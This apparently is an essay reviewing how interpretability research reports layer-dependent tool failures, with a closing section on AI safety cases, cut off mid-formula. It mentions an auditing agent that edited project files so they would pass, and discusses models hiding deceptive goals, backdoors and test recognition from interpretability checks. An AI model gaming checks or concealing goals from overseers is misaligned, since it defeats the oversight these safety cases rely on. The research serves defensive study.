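Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often interpretability papers disclose that a tool failed at particular layers. Such a count would be hard to make from the papers alone, because a paper that omits a layer where the tool failed reads the same as one whose researchers never tested that layer. Existing audits check things such as whether papers state their assumptions, whether their code runs, and whether a result holds under a reasonable change of method, so they provide only indirect evidence about how layer failures are reported. If papers in a field often omit one kind of methodological detail, they may well omit others, but not necessarily at the same rate.

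### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the statistical term for assumptions that must hold for the data to single out one causal explanation. For example, a researcher who concludes from a patching experiment that a component is the mechanism behind a behaviour must assume that the patch did not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused.

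One audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers on circuits, patching, SAEs, probing and related methods, with a single coder examining the text of each. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five papers used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required. Three more did this with caveats. Only two papers clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about how validation can mislead.

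In an extension to 30 papers, two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Neither recorded a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but this is weak evidence, since an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

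Those disagreements were frequent. A common measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26), which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. κ was 0.43 for whether a paper used a validation score in place of assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

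The audit is good evidence that ten papers, several of them influential, lacked a practice that is standard in econometrics. Its sample was not random, so it cannot show how common this is across the field. It also did not record which layers the papers tested. A paper could state all its causal assumptions without reporting the layers where a tool failed, or the reverse.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, audited the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed both the method and the claim on a three-level scale: observing a correlation (1), intervening (2), and establishing what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention (3). The gap is then

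gap = max(0, level of the claim − level of the method)

A probe that predicts a concept from a layer's activations provides level 1 evidence. If the paper concludes that the layer "encodes" the concept, that claim is at level 3, so the gap between claim and evidence is 2 levels. Joshi and colleagues found a gap in 53.5% of claims (95% interval about 44% to 63%). The rate of gaps averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

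These figures depend heavily on how one reads ordinary words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the concept, and "the circuit" to mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested solely on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. Language models did the coding, humans checked part of it, and agreement among seven models was only moderate. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

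The audit found that some papers tested a single dataset but stated their findings more generally. A paper that tests one layer and draws a conclusion about the whole model overgeneralizes in the same way, but the audit did not count such cases.

### The token where researchers measure a latent

Researchers often test how much an SAE latent matters by deleting it at only one token, usually the one where it is most active, even though it may be active at hundreds. Noël points out that which token this is depends on the dictionary being tested.

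Suppose that deleting a latent changes the prediction by 0.1 at one token and by 0.4 at another, in both of two dictionaries. If the latent is most active at the first token in one dictionary and at the second token in the other, measuring only where it is most active will make it seem four times as important in the second dictionary, even though its effect at each token is the same in both.

Noël tested this with six SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All six started from the same random weights, so that a latent with a given number would mean roughly the same thing in each. One had standard training. The others each changed one choice:

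- two kept the decoder close to its starting directions, one more strictly than the other
- one had a learning rate ten times lower
- one had half as many active latents
- one saw the training text in a different order

On average, two of these dictionaries had the same top token for 13.9% of latents. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 text sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because the extra text added more candidate tokens.

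Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from apparent disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents. This share was 7.6% when each dictionary used its own top tokens and 0.0% when all six used the same tokens, meaning that any remaining disagreement was too small to detect. In a repeat on Gemma 3 1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

Part of this fall may be due to the method for choosing shared tokens, which favoured tokens where the latent was strongly active in every dictionary. Noël therefore tried a second rule without that preference. The disputed share was still 0.0% for Gemma 2 2B, but 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so about half of the fall in the smaller model depended on the choice of rule. Both calculations exclude latents with no suitable shared token.

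The six SAEs had little training, but the disagreement about tokens also appears in fully trained ones. Noël matched similar latents between pairs of Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. Depending on the pair, 30% to 48% of matched latents had the same top token. Even among latents with nearly identical directions, the figure reached only about 60%.

Noël also examined five published papers that delete single latents and measure the effect, and concluded that none reports the position of the measurement. However, the audit's own table lists one paper as using a single hand-picked token. The table lists the position as unstated for another of the five, Cho and colleagues' study of single-token latents, although that study averaged effects over all positions where a latent was active. This may be because Noël reviewed only some sections of each paper.

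An earlier version of Noël's study found that a latent's measured importance varied greatly between dictionaries, and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. That analysis used different top tokens for each dictionary, so it could not separate differences between dictionaries from differences between tokens. Repeating the measurements at shared tokens overturned the conclusion, and Noël withdrew it. Several other effects in the project were statistically significant with 96 text sequences but disappeared with 384.

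Noël studied only one layer in each model, so the experiment doesn't show how this problem varies with depth. But the top token for a concept could change from one layer's SAE to the next, so an apparent rise in importance between two layers could come partly from measuring at different tokens.

### One behaviour, early or late in the model

Of the audits, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) comes closest to addressing layer depth. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asked whether two analysts using the same model and tool, but different reasonable settings, would document the same circuit.

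Mahale used indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small as the test case and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, ablation type, circuit score and random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale had registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

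The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n(c) is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N is the total. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. The table shows how many combinations led to each statement:

| Size of circuit | Mainly early layers | Mainly middle layers | Mainly late layers |
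|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 477 | 269 | 2,153 |
| Medium | 36 | 283 | 657 |
| Large | 3,107 | 90 | 489 |

Of the circuits, 47.9% lay mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers. Two analysts who reported only the layers would disagree 57% of the time. However, 84% of the large circuits were mainly early and 74% of the small ones were mainly late, so much of this apparent disagreement about depth comes from how many connections are kept. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement about layers fell to 27%. It was 38% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovery methods found some stable structure.

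The percentages depend on which settings Mahale included. A rule for discarding weak circuits removed 63% to 78% of the combinations for three of the scores but almost none for the fourth, so the fourth accounts for more than half of the results. An expert might also consider some published options much better than others. Still, the study shows that a paper can place a circuit in the late layers when another common setting would have placed it in the early ones, and that readers would have no way to know. The study covers only one small model and one task, so it does not show that circuits in larger models are equally unstable.

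*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave incompatible explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results were not comparable because they used different experimental methods.

### Running the code

Readers can check some omissions only by running a study's code. Mahale planned to run seven discovery methods, but one never produced a circuit because the published library crashed whenever Mahale ran that method on the library's own standard task.

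In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking more widely. They built an AI agent that reads a research report, runs the code, attempts a replication and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, but humans wrote only ten of these. AI agents produced the other 20, of which half were replications of published work and half were answers to open-ended questions.

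More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims, plans and evidence were consistent. These rates do not describe human research, because two thirds of the projects came from AI. However, at most two projects passed every reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human projects failed one or more.

Failing a check did not necessarily mean a result was wrong. The agent evaluated each project three times, and a failure in any run counted. One check also penalized unnecessary repetition in the code. In human projects, Bai and colleagues mostly describe missing or broken materials. One repository lacked the code for a probe analysis and for tests against attacks, although the paper reported results from both. Another contained a notebook file that would not open.

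Some AI-written reports had more serious problems. One concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it came from only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so using the subset made the result look slightly worse.

Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects by hand, with one reviewer per project, and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it could not see or run the code. In early tests, the agent sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass. Still, the drop in agreement suggests that audits based only on reading papers miss a lot. Auditors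 who read the code can also find that researchers ran a tool at layers their paper never mentions.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates whole families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. It rates probing as reproducible but SAEs as not, and finds that no family fully meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements about methods, so they don't show how often individual papers fail to replicate.

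### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability analyses can produce explanations from systems known to lack the relevant mechanism, and calls such explanations "dead salmons". To demonstrate this, the researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones and gave it 300 film review sentences. At each layer, they tested whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations had a p-value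 below 0.05, and a probe also scored better than guessing.

Suppose an analysis tests 50 directions at each of 12 layers, for a total of 600 tests. If none of the directions had a real effect, about 30 tests would still give p-values below 0.05 by chance. A plot of the number of these results at each layer would show only noise. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would remove most of these false positives.

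The harder cases are those in which a result is clearly better than chance but no better than the result from a random network. The explanation scores that Heap and colleagues measured on random transformers are an example. The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on several randomized versions of the network. If k of B randomized versions score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

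p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose a probe scores 78% on the trained model and between 61% and 74% on 20 random ones. The result would be significant, but the trained model would be only 4 points ahead of the best random one, compared with 28 points ahead of guessing. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers to test whether a finding depends on what those layers learned.

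Random networks are only part of the argument. The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that should correctly answer a range of questions q about the network, and defines its error as

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer, answer from e)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the questions cannot determine which one is right. This can happen when either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer, because circuits with only the first or only the second would both reproduce the model's output. More data would not settle which is the mechanism, but deleting the heads one at a time and then together would show that each can replace the other.

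This part of the argument applies even to careful research, because neither correcting for multiple tests nor comparing with random networks guarantees a unique explanation. The paper supports its position with one small demonstration and a review of earlier work. It does not estimate how many published findings are dead salmons or examine whether they are more common at some layers than others.

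### Selected examples and the case for exploration

Critics have also objected to how researchers choose what to show. In *Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* (2024), Casper reviewed a paper in which Anthropic used SAEs to find features in a large Claude model. Before the paper came out, Casper had made ten predictions about what it would achieve. The paper met the three easiest goals, which included proofs of concept, but none of the others, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods.

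Casper described this style of research as "streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept", meaning that researchers looked for results where they were easy to find. The paper barely compared SAEs with simpler methods, and it had not gone through outside peer review. Casper still considered the work useful for science and SAEs worth studying, but objected that the examples didn't show that SAEs could help engineers make models safer, and that Anthropic's publicity encouraged people to think they did.

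Commenters replied that the researchers had stated the limits of their work, including how hard it was to evaluate. One argued that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models at all, and that independent researchers could not run that experiment. Casper agreed that the researchers had been clear about how much work remained, but thought broad claims about interpretable features had still contributed to public misunderstanding. A few good examples can show that a method sometimes works on a large model, but not how often it fails.

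Even when researchers show every example, they can still select their results through their choice of method. Many different SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a researcher may keep adjusting the training until the latents look sensible. Causal methods that search every layer and token for a suitable direction have a related weakness, because a larger search is more likely to find one that works by chance. Testing the result on new kinds of input helps in both cases, because an accidental match should often fail on them.

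The main defence of looser standards is that a young field needs freedom to explore, and fixed benchmarks can lead researchers to refine familiar methods instead of trying new ones. Lan and colleagues, who propose shared guidelines, say they are not criticising current practice. They say it was good for the field to begin without strict rules, but think it now has enough experience to start developing some. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. The need to explore is a good reason not to demand a full statistical analysis of every early experiment, but a weaker reason to leave out failed layers. Listing the layers tested takes only a sentence and would help other researchers decide where to look next.

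The absence of a check from a paper also doesn't prove that nobody ran it. Noël expects that researchers applied controls in some of the five audited papers without writing them up. In an earlier draft, Noël measured latents at their most active token without saying so, because this did not seem like a choice. Researchers could easily leave out their choice of layer for the same reason. Someone who uses layer 12 because a ready-made SAE exists for it may not think to explain why, or to mention that nobody tried the others.

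## What do papers do with a layer at which the tool failed?

A researcher who gets a poor score at layer 20 has to decide what to tell readers about it. The decision affects how other people use the tool, since they may want to apply it at layers the original study did not emphasize. Most papers treat a poor layer in one of five ways:

- *Reported and explained.* The paper gives the low score and a reason with evidence behind it, such as an experiment that removes the suspected cause.
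- *Reported without a tested explanation.* The paper gives the low score, and any reason it offers is a guess.
- *Appendix only.* The scores by layer appear in an appendix, while the main results use one layer or combine several.
- *Not tested.* The researchers chose one layer, or a few, and did not run the tool anywhere else.
- *Dropped.* The researchers ran the tool at a layer, got a poor result and left it out. Outsiders can discover this only through an earlier draft, the code or a replication.

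Reporting a failure counts as disclosure even if the report is in an appendix or gives no reason for the failure. A researcher who tested only one layer can disclose the gap by naming that layer and stating that the others are untested. Leaving a layer untested is not hiding a failure, because the tool's performance there is unknown and might be better.

The same categories apply when a low score is correct, for instance because the layer no longer holds the information. Readers need to see the score whether or not the tool failed.

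### Nine works compared

The table sorts nine works by how they treat a layer at which the tool failed. They were included because they contain something of interest about depth, so they probably disclose more than a typical paper does. The sample illustrates the treatments but can't show how common each one is.

| Work | What happened across layers | What readers get | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
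| Mai and colleagues | Stitching did badly at early cuts | A likely cause, and better training that removed part of the problem | Reported and explained |
| Delisle and Tan | The most important SAE latents were hard to reproduce where massive activations dominated | Two interventions on the suspected cause | Reported and explained |
| Karvonen and colleagues, absorption score | An earlier version of the score stops working in late layers | A reason and a replacement | Reported and explained |
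| Gurnee and colleagues | Lens readouts were noise in the first third of the model | The failure, with its cause left open | Reported without a tested explanation |
| He and colleagues | Explanation scores dipped in the middle | The dip, beside a claim of success at all depths | Reported without a tested explanation |
| Karvonen and colleagues, unlearning score | Scores were near zero at the latest layer tested | Plots and a short comment | Appendix only |
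| Szablewski and colleagues | The best layer varied with the tool and the quirk | The best score in the main results, the breakdown elsewhere | Appendix only |
| Lieberum and colleagues | The main comparison used one middle layer per model | Fidelity curves for the other layers | Appendix only |
| Chen and colleagues | One pair of layers for each pair of models | The rule for choosing the pair | Not tested |
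| Tiwari and colleagues | One layer for the main experiment | The reason for choosing it | Not tested |

Karvonen and colleagues handled two late-layer problems differently in SAEBench. One involved the absorption score, which measures how often latents fail to activate on inputs they should cover. For example, a latent for words that start with S might not activate on 5% of such words because more specific latents activate instead. David Chanin and colleagues, who first described absorption, detected it partly by deleting the specific latents and checking whether the model got worse at a spelling task. In late layers the deletion has no effect, because attention has already moved the information to the final token, so the original score could miss absorption there entirely.

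Karvonen and colleagues explain this problem and avoid it by measuring how much each latent contributes to a probe's direction for the letter. This measurement works at any layer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave less attention to the unlearning score, which was close to zero for every dictionary size at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. In an appendix, they describe the variation between layers as substantial and consistent with earlier work, but they do not explain the low scores. In the limitations section, they write only that SAE behaviour "may vary" across layers. Someone who reads that section without the appendix would not learn that they had already observed such variation.

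A paper can also report the failure in its main text alongside a summary that plays it down. He and colleagues open their section on depth by saying that their explainer remains faithful in early, middle and late layers. They then describe a drop in all three scores at 50% depth and suggest, without testing it, that features there are "inherently more difficult to articulate". They find the dip again in Gemma 2 27B, take the similar pattern as evidence that their method generalizes, and leave that model's larger swings to future work. Their limitations section covers computing cost and model architecture but not depth. The paper contains enough information for a careful reader to judge the method, but its conclusion alone would lead someone to expect the method to work equally well throughout the model.

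Szablewski and colleagues state in their figure captions that each main result is the best of two or three layers. They also tried SAEs at layer 22 of the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of twelve model variants scored above the noise floor, and only barely. They moved these results to an appendix, explained why in the main text, and limited their conclusion to that dictionary and layer. This is a good way to report a failure at a single layer. But their limitations section does not mention layers, even though they describe the tools in the appendix as strongly dependent on layer.

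The same appendix shows the risk of copying a choice of layer from an earlier study. Szablewski and colleagues based their logit lens test on work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who focused on the middle layer. If Szablewski and colleagues had copied that choice, they would have missed the strong late-layer scores and concluded that the lens almost never worked.

Chen and colleagues state how they chose their layers. They fixed a layer in one model, usually near the middle, and paired it with the layer of the other model whose activations correlated with it most. This rule favours pairs that are likely to stitch well, so their results provide little evidence about other pairs. That is reasonable for a study that aimed to move SAEs between models with little compute, as long as nobody cites it as evidence about stitching in general.

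Reporting a failure can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues reported noise at early layers, so other researchers knew where to look, and the R-lens is an attempt to repair the lens at those layers.

A study can also cover many layers without showing how they differ. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that had seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. They suspected that many of these latents only respond to words that are common in such solutions, such as "wait". They inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent into ordinary text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents, depending on which of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset they used. That range could reflect a strong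 trend with depth or no trend, and only the scores for individual layers can show which.

None of the nine works is known to have left out a layer at which its tool failed. Showing that a paper did so would take evidence such as saved results for a layer it never mentions. A failed replication at a new layer would not be enough, since the original researchers may never have tried that layer.

### How Google DeepMind published a failure

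In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal research notes on a project that had not worked. Their team had put much of its effort into SAEs, including Gemma Scope, and wanted to know whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a task that people outside interpretability care about. They chose to use Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

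The researchers expected SAEs to help with unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, so it can pick up accidental quirks of its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should pick up fewer of these quirks if the latents correspond to real concepts. They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks.

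The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE latent did worse. Probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on new data, contrary to the team's prediction. The researchers then trained the SAEs further on the model's own chat responses, in case not having seen such data had put them at a disadvantage. This helped but did not close the gap.

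They also disclosed that the comparison was unfair to SAEs in one way. The SAE latents had helped them notice formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They removed these differences, which might have misled the linear probe, before the final test. They thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

The DeepMind team decided to do less research on SAEs, at least in the short term. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. The team based this decision partly on its own probing result and partly on other groups' recent findings that SAEs did poorly at probing, unlearning and steering. It also thought that a major advance should have produced clear successes more easily.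 Some work on SAEs continued, and six of the eight researchers released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Publishing the result let other people challenge its interpretation. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better. Marks also argued that when a simple method from outside interpretability performs better, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. A member of the team replied that a gap this large still counted against SAEs, because it suggested they had failed to find the right concepts.

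The team compared SAEs with linear probes at layer 20 of 42, where it had found probing most reliable, so the result cannot show whether the gap between the two methods changes with depth.

### Why failures go missing

The DeepMind researchers published notes because they did not consider the material a good fit for a paper. Most researchers have less freedom to publish such notes, and a poor score at one layer is a much smaller result than theirs. Lan and colleagues observe that small counterexamples, replications and partial results tend to end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where few people find them and they may disappear. One commenter on the DeepMind post gave the example of a 2023 project that found that directions from linear probes were no use for steering a model, while the difference between two class averages worked well. The finding appeared only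 as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that it might have deserved its own paper.

Page limits have a similar effect. A conference paper has room for only a few main figures, and a plot that shows where the method fails takes space from plots that show what it can do. Moving the failure plot to an appendix is often the obvious solution, but fewer people will see it there.

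Computing cost explains why many layers remain untested. Running all of SAEBench takes about 110 minutes for one SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, plus 152 minutes of preparation, on a single consumer graphics card. If every layer needs its own preparation, one SAE at each of the 26 layers takes

26 × (110 + 152) = 6,812 minutes

or just under five days. But Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE in three sizes and at six levels of sparsity, which makes 126 SAEs for one layer. Evaluating all of these at every layer would take at least 250 days on the same card, and someone would first have to train more than 3,000 SAEs. Cost is therefore a good reason not to repeat the whole study at every layer, but a weaker reason not to test one published SAE per layer.

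Failures can also go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them. Suppose a researcher tries a new method at layers 8, 14 and 20 in the first week of a project, finds that it works only at layer 14, and runs the remaining experiments there. When the researcher writes the paper, the early runs may seem like debugging rather than results. The paper will then describe layer 14 accurately but leave out the failures at layers 8 and 20.

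### What choosing the best of 26 layers does to a score

A full sweep inflates the reported score when the researcher chooses the best layer and scores it on the same data. Suppose that a probe has a true accuracy of 75% at every layer of a 26-layer model, and that the test set contains 400 statements. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

If the errors at different layers are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 26 scores is on average 1.98 standard errors above the true accuracy. For a probe that is right 75% of the time, the researcher would therefore report about 79.3% on average. A standard 95% confidence interval around the highest score would miss the true accuracy nearly half the time, because it doesn't account for the other 25 scores. The highest score would also give no basis for claiming that the model stores the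 concept at that layer.

If testing every layer on the same statements gives any two layers' errors a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

1.98 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

Error shared by all layers raises or lowers every score together, so it does not affect which layer scores highest. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls from 4.3 points to 1.9. The inflation is also smaller when one layer is truly much better than the rest, since that layer would usually score highest anyway.

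Selecting the best layer distorts a comparison more when the two tools get different numbers of attempts. If one tool runs at a fixed layer and an equally good one gets the best of 26, the second will appear better by up to 4.3 points in this example. The effect is much smaller when only a few layers are tried. The best score from two equally good layers is too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best from three by about 0.85. Szablewski and colleagues used two or three layers, and warn that their intervals for activation oracles do not account for the choice of layer. They gave each tool the same number of attempts on every variant, so the selection should affect comparisons between variants less than the scores themselves.

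Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels (2025) encountered the same problem when choosing between methods instead of layers. They compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets, using AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When they took the better of the two test scores on each dataset, SAE probes seemed to help on very noisy data. But a user has to choose a method before seeing the test results. When they chose using separate validation data, they could not reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the earlier gains were probably due to chance.

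A stronger baseline removed much of another apparent gain. Kantamneni and Engels first compared SAE probes that used every token in a text with ordinary probes that used only the last one. The SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. They had hoped SAEs would do better, and they published the results as a correction to their own more favourable earlier post.

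### Remedies and what they cost

The most informative remedy is to publish the score at every layer. For probes and the logit lens this takes little compute, and a researcher who used a sweep to choose a layer already has the scores. For SAEs, a reasonable compromise is to test one low-compute configuration at every layer and run the complete evaluation at a few. The scores from every layer would show whether those few are typical.

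Choosing the layer on held-out data removes the selection bias but leaves less data for measuring accuracy. In the example above, the researcher could choose the layer with 200 statements and measure its accuracy with the other 200. The measured accuracy would then average the true 75%, but its standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Collecting more statements would reduce the error. Where labels are scarce, the researcher can swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and average the results.

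Researchers can also state why they chose a layer, even if the reason is only that a published SAE exists for it. Readers then know that the results did not drive the choice. Lan and colleagues point to a precedent in biology, where a standard called MIAME lists the minimum information that researchers must report about experiments on gene activity. A similar minimum for depth could include:

- the number of layers in the model, and which of them the researchers tested
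- any other layers they tried during development
- how they chose the main layer, and on which data
- the score at every layer they tested, in an appendix if necessary

It would also help if abstracts and conclusions matched the results at each depth. He et al. could have written that their explanations were best at 30% depth and dipped at 50%, which takes no more words than claiming success at all depths.

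Researchers can publish failures in journals for negative results, and mainstream outlets sometimes accept them too. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the study by Ma and colleagues, and the forum LessWrong featured the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results. Both concerned a popular method, which probably helped. A poor score at one layer of one model would rarely be enough for a separate publication, and readers of the original paper might never find one.

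Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative review to supplement peer review. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and partial results on a shared platform, where others could comment on them and revise them at any time. Someone who found that a published probe fails at layer 25 could attach that result to the original claim without writing a paper. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, so that it could alert people when a problem was found in a result they had built on. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. An early example is that researchers should evaluate on random or complete data and report negative cases.

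The main burden is the time people must spend posting the results, checking them and keeping the guidelines up to date. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless people actively took part. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and recommend against relying on the system until it has been tested in practice.

Reporting rules alone cannot reveal an omitted failure, because a researcher can follow them and still list only the layers that worked. Registering the layers before the main experiment, as Mahale did with a whole analysis plan, would make the omission visible. Preregistration suits a confirmatory test better than early exploration, when researchers may not yet know which layers are worth testing. They could explore on one model or dataset, then register the layers and run the final test on another.

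## What do depth-dependent failures mean for safety cases?

An unreported failure at some layer does the most harm when someone later relies on the tool to decide whether an AI system is safe to use. Developers have begun to set out their reasons for such decisions in safety cases, a format engineers have long used for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement the developer wants to establish, such as "this model will not sabotage our research". The evidence is what the developer has observed, in tests or in use. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and it should include every assumption. Developers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each.

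### Where interpretability enters

Anthropic's risk reports follow this structure. In the report that covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful goals that it would pursue across many different situations while hiding them. The argument rests on three claims:

- *Training.* Any model that comes out of the company's current training practices is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
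- *Assessment.* Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
- *Concealment.* Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from these tests.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for the assessment claim, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. For the training claim, Anthropic cites its "limited" white-box investigation of earlier models, which examined their internals, as further reassurance that those models were not hiding anything. In another report with the same three claims, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability investigations under the concealment claim. A blind spot in the tools could therefore weaken all three claims.

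How much a blind spot matters depends on what the developer uses the tool for. The most demanding use is proof of absence, where the developer concludes from the tool alone that a model lacks a bad trait. If the tool misses the trait, the conclusion is wrong. When interpretability is one line of evidence among several, other evidence may still reveal what the tool missed. The least demanding use is to generate leads, which investigators confirm or reject by other means. When the tool errs, they miss a lead or spend time on a false one.

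*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that supplied leads during the audit of Opus 4.6. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The tool pointed to cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this, and the researchers then checked them with independent methods. Such cases can weaken the evidence from behavioural tests, since a model may behave better in a test that it recognizes. Anthropic cites its use of interpretability tools as one reason to think that test recognition did not hide important problems in Opus 4.6.

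The risk reports make it hard to tell which layers the investigators examined. The Opus 4.6 report and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, both refer readers to the models' system cards for the white-box investigations. The findings Anthropic reproduces from the Opus 4.6 system card mention interpretability once and name no layers. They are a summary, so this doesn't show that the investigation was narrow. But someone who reads only the safety argument cannot judge whether investigators applied the tools to the right layers.

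### The premises behind "we looked inside and found nothing"

Suppose a developer examines a model's activations for signs of deception, finds none and concludes that the model is not deceptive. The conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. A deceptive model would represent its deception in its activations on the prompts that the developer used.
2. The representation would be at a layer that the developer examined.
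3. It would have a form that the tool can read at that layer.
4. The developer knows how often the tool detects such representations.
5. The developer would have reported any alarms, and any layers at which the tool failed its own tests.

The deception might be inactive during the tests. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and Anthropic expects such narrow behaviours to be especially hard to catch. Deception could also result from many small tendencies that no single direction in the activations represents. Examining more layers would not help with either problem.

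Depth failures mainly weaken the assumptions about location and form. For example, an auditor who applied the logit lens to Szablewski and colleagues' submarine models only at layer 7 would have missed a quirk that was obvious at the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues' SAE explanation scores dipped at layer 20, next to the layer where truth probes are most accurate. Explanations were therefore poor where an auditor would have most reason to look for deception, although the scores cover latents in general, and those related to truth may be easier to explain.

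Some failures are obvious to the person using the tool. Lenses produce noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and nobody would mistake that noise for evidence of safety. An SAE can fail without warning, because massive activations can make its explained variance score look almost perfect. A developer who relied on that score would have little reason to doubt a result that showed no safety problems.

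However, a safety case does not need a tool that works at every layer. A trait that affects the model's answers has to influence the last layers somehow, so one layer where the trait is readable and the tool works could be enough. Noise at layer 5 doesn't matter if the same lens would detect the trait at layer 60. The developer needs evidence that such a layer exists for the trait in question. Evidence from other traits may not carry over, since the best layer for steering differed between the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues studied.

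### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. Let p be the probability of a bad trait before the check, s the tool's sensitivity and a its false alarm rate. The risk that remains after a clean result is

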